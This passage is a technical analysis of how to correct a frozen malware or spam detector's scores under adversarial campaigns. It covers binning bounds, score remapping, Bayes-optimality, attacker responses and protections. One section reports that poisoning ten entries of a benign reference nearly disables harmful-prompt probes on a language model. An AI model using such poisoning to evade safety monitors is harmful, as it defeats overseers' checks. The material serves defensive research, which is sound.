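The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. K limits how quickly the true probability can change with the score: if a share p of all files fall between two scores, the probability can change by at most K·p from one to the other.

With 1,000 files, ten bins and δ = 0.1, the first bound limits the error in a typical bin's share to 0.18. With 100 bins the limit is 0.78, which is almost useless. These are worst-case limits, so they are looser than the ordinary standard error of 0.05 for one bin of 100 files.

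Ignoring logarithms, the total bound is smallest when the number of bins grows as n^(1/3), and the risk then shrinks as n^(−2/3). With eight times as many labels, an operator should use twice as many bins and can expect about a quarter of the risk. The result does not determine how many bins to start with, because that depends on K. In the simulations, the risk changed slowly around the best number of bins, so a moderately wrong choice increased it only slightly.

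The result is more useful as a guide to how the number of bins should grow than as a guarantee for a small campaign. With the constant that Sun and colleagues suggest for their proof, the guarantee would require about 128,000 labelled files for ten bins at δ = 0.1. They also assume that the true probability never falls as the score rises, and a useful reversal violates this assumption. The sharpness part of the result depends on the assumption, though the calibration part does not, and they leave relaxing it to future work.

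The same paper has a weaker bound on the sharpness part, 2/b, that is easy to extend. Its proof adds up how much the true probability varies within each bin, and this total is at most 1 if the probability never falls. If the probability both rises and falls, the total is at most V, the sum of all its rises and falls, and the bound becomes 2V/b. In the symmetrical campaign, V is about 2.7. The probability also drops abruptly at the old threshold, so no finite K exists and the 1/b² bound, which shrinks faster, does not apply. Balancing the weaker bound against the calibration part suggests that the number of bins should grow as √n, faster than under Sun and colleagues' rule.

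Binning is also limited because its output reflects the prior in the labelled sample. If attackers keep their methods but send more or less malware, the operator can correct for this without refitting the bins, by multiplying each bin's odds of malice by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old, estimated using new labels. Sun and colleagues simulated a fall in the prior from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 old labels and 100 new ones. Adjusting the old bins gave an average risk of 0.0034, compared with 0.019 for leaving them unchanged and 0.051 for fitting new bins to the 100 new labels alone.

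### The digit and malware experiments

In 2019, Echauz and colleagues tested density-based remapping on two neural networks. The first recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images, with more than 99% accuracy. The researchers turned its ten outputs into a single score for "1" against "not 1", equal to half the difference between the network's output for "1" and its highest output for any other digit.

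On a sample of 2,400 ordinary images, the network made only two natural errors, too few to show how errors are distributed. The researchers therefore created 2,400 false positives and 2,400 false negatives with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. They first used some of these errors to estimate the interval, −1.6 to 1.6, for testing reversal in ordinary traffic.

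To remap the scores, they simulated a campaign in which half of all inputs were errors and estimated new densities for the two classes. The densities crossed three times, as in the one-dimensional model. Remapping the scores removed a dent in the original ROC curve.

The malware test used a network with about 841,000 parameters, trained on half a million executable files. The network read up to 700,000 raw bytes of each file. Echauz and colleagues made it less accurate than it could have been so that changes in its ROC curve would be easier to see. They tested it on 2,000 clean and 2,000 malicious files from the month after training.

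The byte-appending attack, which tried a constant filling and then random chunks, produced 512 false positives and 524 false negatives. Adding the 357 natural false positives and 498 natural false negatives gives 1,891 errors among 5,036 files, or 37.5%.

Echauz and colleagues say the whole ROC curve fell to around the chance line, but judging by their counts, the effect seems milder at the original threshold. The false-positive rate there rose from 18% to 35% and the true-positive rate fell from 75% to 60%, which still left the operating point 25 percentage points above the chance line. The curve must have fallen further towards its ends, where the attack had placed its scores.

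The remapped scores restored part of the curve. The estimated probability of malice crossed one half four times, an even number, so the function makes the same decision at both ends of the score range. The unequal bandwidths alone would produce this, because the wider malicious bell curves dominate beyond the data on both sides. At least one of the four crossings could therefore be an artefact of the smoothing.

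The paper shows the repaired curves but gives no AUC values for them, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with that of other methods. It also describes no held-out campaign data. Echauz and colleagues appear to have drawn the repaired curves from the same scores they used to estimate the densities. This favours the method, because each file raises the estimated density of its own class at its own score. With about 2,500 files per class, the effect is negligible where there are many scores, but it can determine which class the method assigns to an isolated file in a tail.

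A larger concern is that the correction was fitted and tested on the same attack, with the same mixture of altered and ordinary files. The experiments show that a score can retain enough information for a repair, but not how well a function fitted to one day's files would work on the next day's. To test that, an operator would have to fit the function to files from early in a campaign and measure its error rates on later files, preferably made from different originals.

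### Precomputed corrections

Collecting labels takes time, and the detector keeps making errors in the meantime. Echauz and colleagues propose, but did not test, preparing corrections in advance by simulating many possible campaigns. Each simulation creates extra errors by sampling from the scores of the model's natural errors, mixes them with correctly classified inputs in a chosen proportion, and computes the best remapping. The operator stores these remappings in a table and deploys the closest match when a campaign begins.

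In their one-dimensional model, two numbers are enough to choose the entry. Let w₁ be the share of malicious inputs that the original detector now misjudges and w₀ the share of benign ones. The new log-likelihood ratio is

s + ln[(1 − w₁)/0.931] − ln[w₀/0.069] for s above 0

s + ln[w₁/0.069] − ln[(1 − w₀)/0.931] for s below 0

An operator could estimate both shares to within about ten percentage points from 100 labelled files of each class, while estimating two complete densities takes far more files. The table therefore saves labels as well as time, but only if the errors attackers cause have the same scores as natural errors.

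Their own malware attack violated this condition. Natural errors are most common near the threshold, but none of the altered files scored between −4 and 4. Suppose a similar attack in the one-dimensional model forces half of each class into errors, all with scores beyond ±4. The two error rates would match the table's entry for the symmetrical campaign, so the correction would reverse decisions between −2.597 and 2.597. It would fix none of the forced errors and would reverse many correct decisions. Accuracy would fall from 50% to about 43%.

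Echauz and colleagues suggest using domain knowledge to guide the simulations, since attacks on images tend to produce scores near the threshold, while attacks with malware can produce extreme ones. A table could include both kinds of campaign, but to choose an entry, the operator would then need to know at which scores the errors occur as well as how many there are.

### Leaving the layer on permanently

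They also propose, again without testing it, keeping the remapping in place all the time and refitting it continuously. They expect it to leave the detector's output unchanged in ordinary traffic. The operator would not have to decide when an attack had begun or ended, and the range of scores whose decisions are reversed would shrink as the attack faded, after a delay while new labels came in.

The layer leaves the output unchanged only if the original detector is calibrated for equal priors and the density estimates are exact, which they are not with finite data. In the example detector before any attack, Silverman's rule gives a bandwidth of about 1.25 for 200 files of each class. Smoothing widens both distributions, which on average reduces the log-likelihood ratio from s to 0.91s. At a prior of 1% and equal costs, this effectively raises the threshold from 4.6 to about 5.0 and lowers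 the detection rate from 80% to 77%.

That loss is small on average, but a single fit also has random errors, which matter most at the low false-positive rates at which malware detectors operate. Echauz and colleagues consider a detector that flags fewer than 0.1% of benign files. On average, fewer than one file in a sample of 200 benign files would score above such a threshold, so the estimated density there depends almost entirely on the bandwidth. A permanent layer could reduce this risk by keeping the original decision unless recent labels strongly support a reversal.

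### Several attacks at once

A remapping gives a given score the same decision, whichever attack produced it. In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) describe the problem this causes for detectors of altered images. One such detector uses a vision network's highest class probability as its signal. When an attack made objects vanish from the network's output, the detector's ROC curve fell below the chance line. They point out that inverting the detector's decisions would fix that curve but would also invert its decisions for every other kind of alteration.

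Their measurements for another method, feature squeezing, show how much inverting decisions can reduce performance. It compares the network's predictions for an image with its predictions for simplified versions of the same image. Its AUC was 34.6% for images with added Gaussian noise but between 80.9% and 83.5% for four adversarial attacks. Inverting every decision would raise the AUC for noise to 65.4% but lower it to between 16.5% and 19.1% for the attacks.

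Reversing decisions within a limited interval does less damage than inverting a whole detector, but it can still help against one attack and hurt against another. Suppose some inputs in the one-dimensional model come from the symmetrical campaign, whose errors lie near the threshold, and the rest come from the campaign that forces errors beyond ±4. Reversing decisions between −2.597 and 2.597 raises accuracy by 34 percentage points on the first group and lowers it by 7 on the second. Overall accuracy improves if the first group makes up more than about 18% of inputs, but a customer who receives only the second kind of attack would still see lower accuracy.

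Görnhardt and colleagues studied vision systems, so their example does not show how often malware campaigns conflict in this way. An operator can look for conflicts by measuring the effect of a proposed reversal separately for each customer, file type or known malware family. If the results differ by customer or file type, the operator can avoid the conflict by using a separate function for each group, because it knows the group before making a decision. Each function needs its own labelled files from both classes.

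## When a corrected output is Bayes-optimal

Echauz and colleagues say their remapping "aims to approximate the Bayes optimal mitigation". The remapping can match the Bayes-optimal rule exactly in their one-dimensional model, because the score is the whole input. Their malware detector reduces a whole file to a single score, so a corrected output that is optimal given that score can still make many more errors than the best rule based on the file.

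### Two sources of excess error

Let r(x) be the probability that an input x is malicious in the traffic now arriving. Let r(s) be the probability given only the score, which is the average of r(x) over all inputs that score s. The operator does not know r(s) and uses an estimate, r̂(s). With equal costs, each of these probabilities gives a rule that flags an input when the probability exceeds one half. The corrected detector's excess error is then the sum of two parts:

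error using r̂(s) − error using r(x) = [error using r̂(s) − error using r(s)] + [error using r(s) − error using r(x)]

The first bracket is the estimation loss, which comes from fitting the correction imperfectly. The second is the score-only loss, which comes from ignoring everything about the input except its score. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, 2025) derive this split for any costs and call the two parts calibration regret and grouping regret.

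Neither part can be negative. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof that covers any set of features, including a network's output. A rule that uses only the score must either flag or pass all inputs with a given score. Flagging is wrong with probability 1 − r(s), and passing is wrong with probability r(s). The rule based on r(s) chooses the option less likely to be wrong at every score, so it has the lowest average error of any rule that uses only the score.

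The same reasoning limits the estimation loss. The rules based on r(s) and r̂(s) disagree only where the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of one half. The wrong choice there raises the error by |2r(s) − 1|, which is twice the distance from r(s) to one half. Because one half lies between r(s) and r̂(s), that distance is at most |r(s) − r̂(s)|. Averaging over all scores gives

estimation loss ≤ 2 · E|r(s) − r̂(s)|

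With unequal costs, the rules flag when the probability exceeds c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN), and the 2 in the bound becomes c_FP + c_FN.

The bound is often loose, because an error in the probability matters only if it changes the decision. In the earlier binning example, 60% of the files in the bin around −6 were malicious, and estimating that share from 100 labelled files gave a standard error of 5 percentage points. The average absolute error is then about 4 points, so the bound allows a loss of 8 points in that bin. But the estimate falls below one half only about 2% of the time, and the loss is then 20 points, so the expected loss is about 0.4 points.

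An operator should therefore judge a correction by the decisions it leads to, not by its average calibration error. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets. Their estimate of the loss from miscalibration accounted for 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression improved decisions. Standard measures of calibration error predicted the improvement poorly.

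### What the score leaves out

The score-only loss is zero for every prior and every pair of costs only if all inputs with the same score have the same probability of being malicious. Equivalently, the new likelihood ratio p(x|1)/p(x|0) must depend on x only through the score s, a property statisticians call sufficiency. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, points out that treating an input's new probability as a function of its old one assumes sufficiency under the new distribution. He calls this assumption natural-looking but strong.

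For a single prior and pair of costs, a weaker condition is enough: all inputs with the same score must lie on the same side of the decision threshold. If some files at a score have a probability of 0.6 and others 0.9, the best decision at equal costs is still to flag them all.

A score that was sufficient before an attack remains sufficient if the attackers change how often each score occurs within each class but not the mix of files at each score within a class. They might do this by sending more copies of all the malware that already fools the detector. This multiplies the old likelihood ratio at x by a factor that depends only on s. But an attacker who appends bytes creates new kinds of file, which may not resemble the natural errors with the same score, so the score may no longer be sufficient.

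Suppose a detector gives only two scores, −6 and +6. Of 1,000 files, 900 are benign and score −6, and 100 are malicious and score +6, so the detector makes no errors. Attackers then add a block of padding to 60 of the malicious files, which lowers their scores to −6. Nine of the benign files happen to contain a similar block.

| Score | Padding block | Benign files | Malicious files |
|---|---|---|---|
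| +6 | No | 0 | 40 |
| −6 | Yes | 9 | 60 |
| −6 | No | 891 | 0 |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best output correction is to keep the original decisions, which miss 60 malicious files. Reversing the decision at −6 would catch them but cause 900 false alarms. A network retrained to recognise the padding could flag the 69 padded files and make only nine errors. The 51-error difference is entirely score-only loss, so labelling more files to improve the correction would not reduce it. If a miss were more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, the best output correction would be to flag every file.

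Perez-Lebel and colleagues show how to bound this loss using V(s), the variance of r(x) among inputs with the same score. For equal costs and r(s) below one half, their bounds are

2[V(s) − r(s)(½ − r(s))] ≤ score-only loss at s ≤ √(V(s) + (½ − r(s))²) − (½ − r(s))

where a negative lower bound counts as zero. In the example, r(−6) is 0.0625 and V(−6) is 0.050, so the loss at that score must be between 4.6% and 5.4%. The actual loss is 51 errors among 960 files, or 5.3%. The same variance could do more damage if r(s) were close to one half, where the bounds would be 10% and 22%.

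To estimate V(s), an operator can group the inputs by their other features and compare the share of malicious inputs between groups at similar scores. This estimate misses any variation within the groups. In the hate-speech experiments, methods that used more than the score improved on isotonic regression by varying amounts. A group-based estimate of the score-only loss accounted for about half of that variation, while AUC and calibration error each accounted for a tenth or less.

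Those experiments also suggest that the gains from correcting outputs soon reach a limit. Retraining the network's last layer gave larger gains than isotonic regression, but none of the four other recalibration methods did. The datasets contained no deliberate attacks, so the difference in gains between retraining and recalibration may not be the same under attack.

In Yang and colleagues' tests on GenImage fakes generated by BigGAN, RINE reached 98.45% accuracy with a fitted threshold, while CNNSpot stayed at about chance. RINE's result shows that the images contained usable evidence, but reversing CNNSpot's decisions at its mean score would have raised its accuracy only to about 62%.

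An operator can sometimes reduce the score-only loss without retraining the network. Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose estimating a separate probability for each combination of score and feature group. In the example, separate probabilities for padded and unpadded files would cut the errors from 60 to nine. But the operator has to find a useful grouping and get labels for each group. In the hate-speech experiments, this method used fewer resources than fine-tuning but improved decisions less.

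A second detector can also supply missing information. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding two models' log-odds gives the best rule that uses both scores if the scores are calibrated and independent within each class and the classes are equally common. Across eleven datasets with natural shifts, they calibrated a standard and a robust model on ordinary data and averaged their probabilities. The combination averaged 74.5% accuracy on shifted data, compared with 65.2% for the standard model and 72.3% for the robust one. But when a shift made the standard model's cues point to the wrong class, the combination was less accurate than the robust model alone. Evasion can also make a detector's score point to the wrong class, so an operator should refit the combination using labels from the campaign.

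### Conditions for each correction

When only the prior has changed, adding a constant offset to a calibrated score corrects it exactly, so the estimation loss is zero if the operator knows the new prior. The corrected output is also Bayes-optimal given the whole input if the score was sufficient before the change. Otherwise, some score-only loss may remain.

When the likelihood ratio rises with the score, a single threshold is enough. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the threshold to where r(s) reaches the required probability is as good as recalibrating every score. They say it also takes as much work, because both methods require estimating the calibrated probabilities, but it takes less when the prior and costs are fixed. An operator can then choose the threshold that minimises errors on labelled inputs, as Yang and colleagues do, without estimating r(s) far from the threshold.

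When r(s) crosses the required probability more than once, the operator needs to remap the scores. Replacing s with the true r(s) gives the best rule on scores but does not reduce the score-only loss. The repairs by Echauz and colleagues on digits and malware are therefore attempts at the best rule on scores. Echauz and colleagues did not test whether that rule is also optimal on the images or files themselves.

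Under covariate shift that leaves r(s) the same, a rule that was the best one on scores remains so if the costs have not changed. Echauz and colleagues give an example in their one-dimensional model, where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the probability that an input with score s is malicious. They choose a new distribution of scores, m(s), and set

p(s|1) = 2 · m(s) · σ(s)

p(s|0) = 2 · m(s) · [1 − σ(s)]

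The classes remain equally common, and Bayes' rule gives σ(s) again. Half of m(s) for these inputs comes from the scores of inputs that the detector ordinarily classifies correctly, and half from the scores of those it ordinarily misclassifies, so many more scores are near the threshold. The error rate rises from 6.9% to 16.6% because the inputs are harder to classify. No correction can lower it, because the detector is still Bayes-optimal on the whole input.

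Echauz and colleagues doubt that an adversary could cause this shift, because adding adversarial inputs would not give it enough control over the traffic. Their doubt is reasonable for a shift that matches the formula exactly, since an attacker would need to keep the right proportion of malicious inputs at every score. An approximate version could arise without an attack, for instance if customers began installing more software that is hard to classify.

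### Testing the assumption behind a constant correction

Yang and colleagues also claim Bayes-optimality for their added constant, under assumptions they call mild. If the distribution of real images stays the same, the new log-odds that an image x is fake are the old log-odds plus two terms:

ln[p_new(x|1)/p_old(x|1)] + the change in the prior's log-odds

The second term is a constant. They assume the first term is also approximately constant for all images from the new generator, because each generator leaves consistent traces in its images.

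Let A be the region where new fakes occur, and suppose the first term equals k throughout A. The new density there is e^k times the old one. Since the new density must integrate to 1 over A, the share of old fakes that fell in A must be e^(−k). So k cannot be negative, and the new fakes must have the same distribution as the old fakes that fell in A. If k is ln 2, for example, the new generator produces only images from a region that contained half the old fakes. If the old and new fakes cover the same region, k is zero and the distribution of fakes has not changed.

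Requiring the assumption to hold only approximately does not help much. If the two kinds of fake cover the same region and the log-ratio stays within ε of k, then |k| ≤ ε, so the constant correction is no larger than the allowed approximation error.

Yang and colleagues' own results make the subset interpretation implausible. At its original threshold, RINE caught more than 99.9% of fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator it was trained on, but only about 6.5% of those from GLIDE. If GLIDE's fakes were a subset of the old ones, they would have to come from a region containing at most about one in 1,500 of the old fakes. It is much more likely that GLIDE produces images Stable Diffusion 1.4 almost never would.

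The proof is also limited to fake images, but a decision rule has to handle real ones too. The new generator produces nothing outside A, so the Bayes rule on the whole image classifies every image outside A as real. Even if the log-ratio is exactly constant on A, adding a constant to the score would still flag some real images outside A.

The method is better justified as a rule based on scores alone. A single threshold is the best such rule if the ratio p_new(s|1)/p_new(s|0) crosses the required constant only once, from below. That constant is 1 in Yang and colleagues' balanced tests. With enough labels, their search for the lowest total error would find the crossing, even if the log-ratio of new to old fakes is not constant.

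The malware detector shows how much weaker this condition is. When every malicious score drops by 4, the log-ratio of the new malicious score density to the old one is 1.5 − 0.25s, which is far from constant: it falls from 2.5 at a score of −4 to −0.5 at a score of 8. But the new log-likelihood ratio, 0.75(s + 2), crosses zero only once, at −2, so a threshold there is the best rule based on scores alone at equal priors and costs.

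Adding 2 to each score gives the right decisions in that case, but not the right probabilities. If the prior then falls to 1%, an operator who treats s + 2 as the log-odds at equal priors would set the threshold at 2.6 on the original scale, while the best threshold is 4.1. To find the best threshold, the operator would have to refit the constant or also estimate the slope.

### Why unlabelled scores do not determine the correction

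The symmetrical campaign from the one-dimensional model has the same overall score distribution, m(s), as the covariate-shift example. Both cases have equal priors. An operator who knew the prior and had unlimited unlabelled scores still could not tell the two cases apart, even though they require opposite decisions on 55% of inputs.

| Rule | Accuracy in the symmetrical campaign | Accuracy under the covariate shift |
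|---|---|---|
| Original threshold of 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Decisions reversed between −2.597 and 2.597 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Tasche examines the general problem of recalibrating a classifier from unlabelled data when the new prior is known. The recalibrated probabilities must average to that prior, but many functions satisfy this condition. He compares eight recalibration methods on an artificial example with 17 possible scores, in which the prior rises from 1% to 5% and the distribution of scores also changes.

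Seven of the methods produced probabilities that averaged about 5%. The standard formula for a changed prior gave 6%, a sign that the new scores could not be a mixture of the two old class-conditional distributions. For each method, Tasche also calculated the AUC the detector would have if the method's probabilities were correct. Multiplying every probability by the same factor, with a cap at 1, implied an AUC of 0.95. Five methods designed to preserve the original AUC of 0.802 implied about 0.80. It was impossible to determine from the scores and the prior which method was right.

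Tasche favours preserving the AUC in his field, credit risk, where doing so tends to give cautious estimates. Preserving the AUC is a poor default during an adversarial campaign, since evasion often damages the ranking. In all eight methods, the probability never falls as the score rises, which also rules out decision reversals.

To choose a unique correction without labels, an operator has to assume how the old and new distributions are related. Tasche (2017) studies one such assumption, the invariant density ratio, in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*. Both class-conditional distributions may change, but the likelihood ratio p(x|1)/p(x|0) must stay the same for every input. A change in the prior alone satisfies this condition, as does covariate shift that leaves the prior unchanged.

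Under this assumption, the new prior π is the only unknown. Let R be the old likelihood ratio. The prior solves

E[(R − 1)/(1 + π(R − 1))] = 0

where the average is over the new, unlabelled traffic. The equation has a solution between 0 and 1 exactly when the averages of R and 1/R are both greater than 1, and that solution is unique. If the score was calibrated and sufficient, the operator can then correct it with a constant offset.

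But a perfect fit to the unlabelled scores is no evidence that the likelihood ratio has stayed the same. Whenever a solution exists, one can construct two class-conditional distributions that have the old likelihood ratio and together reproduce the new traffic exactly. Tasche uses this construction to generate test data.

The estimates can be badly wrong when the ratio does change. In one of Tasche's experiments, the new likelihood ratio was the square root of the old one, so each input provided weaker evidence. The true prior was 1%, but expectation-maximisation estimated 13% and the confusion-matrix method estimated 16%, even though both used the exact distribution of unlabelled inputs. An operator who used either estimate would lower the threshold far too much.

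Even a correct estimate of the prior can lead to the wrong correction. In the symmetrical campaign, the equation correctly gives π = 50%. The prior has not changed, so the offset is zero and the detector still performs at chance.

Labeling a few inputs can resolve this ambiguity. Between −2.597 and 2.597, the original decisions are correct for 71% of inputs under the covariate shift but only 19% in the symmetrical campaign. If these are the only two possibilities, the operator can label ten randomly chosen inputs from that interval and reverse all decisions there if fewer than five of the ten original decisions were correct. This test picks the wrong rule less than 5% of the time in either case.

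## Testing the correction against an adversary who responds

A Bayes-optimal correction is optimal for one fixed distribution of scores. Attackers who learn what the correction does can change that distribution again, so the operator also needs to know how the corrected detector will perform after they do.

### How attackers can respond to a reversal

The reversal rule catches 84.2% of malicious inputs in the symmetrical campaign from the one-dimensional model. Inputs with scores above 2.597 account for 39.4 percentage points of this, and those with scores between −2.597 and 0 account for the other 44.8. If the attackers then push the evasive half of their inputs below −2.597, the detection rate drops to 39.4%, below the 50% that the uncorrected detector would catch.

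The corrected detector still makes fewer errors overall, because it flags only 15.8% of benign inputs, while the uncorrected detector flags 50%. When the two classes are equally common, its accuracy is 0.62, compared with 0.50 for the uncorrected detector. But attackers in this campaign also alter benign inputs. If they push all the benign inputs they alter above 2.597, the false-positive rate rises to 60.6% and accuracy falls to 0.39, which is worse than guessing.

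Attackers can also exploit the other side of the reversal, because the corrected rule passes files that score between 0 and 2.597, which the original detector flagged. An attacker with a file that scores 8 had to lower its score below 0 to evade the original detector, but only has to lower it below 2.597 to evade the corrected one. The correction therefore makes evasion easier for malware that nobody has disguised yet.

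The operator can refit the correction, but the attackers may simply adapt again. Suppose the evasive inputs below −2.597 have the same score distribution as the benign inputs there. That region contains 50% of malicious inputs and 39.4% of benign ones, so if the two classes are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule flags everything in it. The attackers can respond by moving their scores back to just below 0.

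### Choosing a rule that anticipates the response

An operator can compare how several rules would perform after the adversary responds, instead of fitting the best rule for the current campaign. The table gives each rule's accuracy in the one-dimensional model.

| Rule | No response | Evasive malicious inputs move below −2.597 | Altered benign inputs also move above 2.597 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged threshold of 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
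| Threshold raised to 2.597 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Threshold lowered to −2.597 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Decisions reversed between −2.597 and 2.597 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

If only the malicious inputs can move, raising the threshold has the highest worst-case accuracy. It never catches the evasive half, so its accuracy doesn't drop when that half moves. It is 5 percentage points more accurate than reversal if the attackers respond, but 17 points less accurate if they don't. Reversal therefore has the higher expected accuracy unless a response is more than about 76% likely. If inputs arrive at a steady rate, this means reversal is better as long as the attackers take more than the first quarter of the campaign to respond.

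Research on adversarial classification treats this problem as a game in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied this game for spam filters based on naive Bayes, which sum a log-odds contribution from each word and flag a message if the total exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, a spammer can add at most 20 innocent words to a message and adds just enough to bring the total below the threshold. The corrected filter identifies innocent-looking messages that a spammer could have produced this way and treats them as more likely to be spam. In effect, it reverses the original decision for certain messages just below the threshold.

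The test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The original filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The filter designed to counter the expected attack missed 93 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones.

The same filter would fail badly if the spammers did not respond. It is built on the assumption that spammers disguise every message they can, so it treats a message that looks like undisguised spam, but could have been disguised, as legitimate. In this test, the spammer was able to disguise all 387 messages that the original filter caught, so the new filter would have passed every one if the spammer had sent them unaltered. Dalvi and colleagues report no test on unaltered spam, but this result follows from their formula for the altered distribution.

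A spammer can also get past the new filter by adding several more innocent words than are needed to fool the original one. The new filter treats a message as a possible disguise only if removing one of its innocent words would make the original filter flag it, so a message with several extra words passes both filters, much as attackers in the one-dimensional model pass the reversal rule by moving below −2.597. Dalvi and colleagues exclude such spammers by assuming that the spammer does not know the filter has changed.

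Dalvi and colleagues also simulated many rounds in which both sides kept adapting. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Once spammers had used certain innocent words heavily, the filter treated those words as signs of spam. The spammers then stopped using them, and the words became useful as a disguise again. They conclude that filters of this kind will always need regular human intervention.

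*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) allows the attacker to know more. In this Stackelberg game, the operator commits to a filter, and the senders see it before responding in whatever way costs them least. The operator therefore chooses the filter that will do best after that response. The senders' goals need not be the exact opposite of the operator's. A spammer wants to deliver mail cheaply, not to cause as many filter errors as possible, so designing a filter for the worst case can be too pessimistic.

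Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages at a time and tested them on later mail from four collections. Across 80 test periods, their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 and significantly worse in five. A worst-case version beat that Stackelberg filter in nine periods and lost to it in 48. On the fourth collection, which covered only about three months, the Stackelberg filters had no significant advantage over logistic regression, and Brückner and Scheffer believe the mail had hardly changed. Anticipating a response that apparently never came reduced accuracy only slightly, although training took considerably longer. The results show that the method copes with changing mail, but the spammers in these collections had been responding to other filters, so the method was not tested against an attacker who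 had studied it.

Both teams retrained the whole filter. An operator with a frozen network can apply the same reasoning to an output correction, as in the table above, but has fewer rules to choose from.

### Randomising the threshold

*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) proposes a defence that needs no retraining. Attackers can stay just below a fixed threshold, so the detector instead chooses at random among several operating points on its ROC curve. This forces a rational attacker to use weaker attacks and lowers the detector's expected loss.

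Suppose that a detector flags any account with at least ten failed logins in a day. An attacker guessing passwords makes nine guesses a day and is never caught. Now suppose that the threshold is chosen at random each day to be either five or ten, with equal probability. If the detector catches the attacker, that day's guesses are worth nothing and the attacker also loses the equivalent of two guesses. Making nine guesses is then worth an average of 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 a day, while making four is always safe and worth 4, so the attacker drops to four. A fixed threshold of five would have the same effect on the attacker, but it would flag every forgetful user who has five to nine failed logins in a day, while the random threshold flags about half of them.

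This works because fewer guesses do less damage, but malware with a score of −6 can do as much damage as malware with a score of 4. Its author can therefore go below every threshold in the mix unless the score is hard to lower. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) suggests a better quantity to measure, the attacker's reward. It proves that in its model, at an equilibrium where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender needs only rules that compare the reward from an observed attack with a threshold. Attackers can stay below such a threshold only by accepting a smaller reward. A threshold on a frozen malware detector's score doesn't force them to do that, but an operator might add a limit on something the attacker needs, such as the number of files a program can encrypt before someone reviews it.

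### Corrupting the data behind the correction

Attackers can also target the data the operator uses to fit the correction. Shire and Kim tested this on the benign references used to reset their probes' thresholds after a model update. With a clean reference of 1,000 prompts, the probes flagged between 35% and 72% of harmful prompts. With ten of the 1,000 entries corrupted, they flagged between 0.6% and 1.7%. In four of the nine cases, five corrupted entries were enough to lower detection by at least 10 percentage points. Shire and Kim assume an attacker can change the reference and do not claim that anyone has this access to a real system.

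A few false entries can shift the threshold because a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 benign scores depends on about the ten highest. If ten false entries score higher than every real one, the threshold moves above all the real benign scores.

Checking the threshold on the same reference would miss the problem, because the threshold would still flag 1% of the entries, even though every flagged entry would be false. A separate sample of 1,000 benign inputs would reveal it, because none would reach the threshold. If the true false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no false positives in that sample would be about one in 23,000.

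Quantile transfer, which sets the threshold from unlabelled traffic, was slightly less fragile. When 1% of the traffic sample was corrupt, the probes still flagged between 15% and 49% of harmful prompts, but at 2% they flagged less than 2%. This is probably because some of the traffic was already harmful, so more than ten of the 1,000 prompts scored above the threshold, and ten corrupt prompts were too few to fill all the places above it. But anyone who can send prompts to the system can contribute to its traffic, while changing a stored reference requires special access.

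Score remapping depends on labelled files from both classes, so false labels can undo it. In the earlier example with ten bins, 60 of the 100 files in the bin around −6 were malicious. If 11 of those 60 were falsely labelled benign, the measured malicious share would drop to 49% and the operator would not reverse the decision there.

Methods that adapt the network itself have a similar weakness. Test-time adaptation updates a network's weights using the unlabelled inputs it receives. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) shows that an attacker's inputs can change the predictions for other users' inputs in the same batch, and reports that the attack also worked against existing defences.

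### Protecting the correction

The simplest protection is to restrict who can change the reference data, log every change and verify the stored files before each refit. These measures do not help if the data supplier is compromised or an analyst mistakes a malicious file for a benign one. The operator also cannot lock the reference, because it needs new entries as benign traffic changes. Limiting each source to one or two entries per 1,000 makes corruption harder, provided that an attacker cannot pose as many different sources.

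An operator can also use a quantile estimate that is less sensitive to a few extreme scores, but there is a limit to how much this can help. Suppose that a share ε of the reference may be false and that the threshold flags a share α of all its entries. The share of real benign entries above the threshold is then somewhere between

(α − ε)/(1 − ε) and α/(1 − ε)

where a negative lower value counts as zero. If both shares are 1%, the range is 0% to 1.01%, so the threshold may be above every real entry. If the target is 5% and 1% of entries may be false, the range is only 4.04% to 5.05%. No calculation on the scores alone can narrow these ranges without an assumption about how real benign scores are distributed.

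Discarding the ten highest of 1,000 scores before setting the threshold would remove ten false entries at the top. But if there were no false entries, the operator would be discarding real scores, and a 1% target would give a false-positive rate of about 2%. The operator could instead compute a separate threshold for each source of benign inputs and take the median. This works if most sources are clean, but each source needs enough scores to set its own threshold.

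The operator can also cap how far the threshold may move. Suppose the threshold of the example malware detector, normally 4.6, can change by at most 1 a day. A corrupted reference would then lower detection from 80% to 73% on the first day instead of to almost nothing. The cap also slows legitimate corrections. If every score rose by 4, the threshold would take four days to catch up, and false alarms would stay above normal until then. A patient attacker could still raise the threshold a little every day, so the total movement needs a cap as well. When the threshold reaches either cap, someone should inspect the reference before letting the threshold move further.

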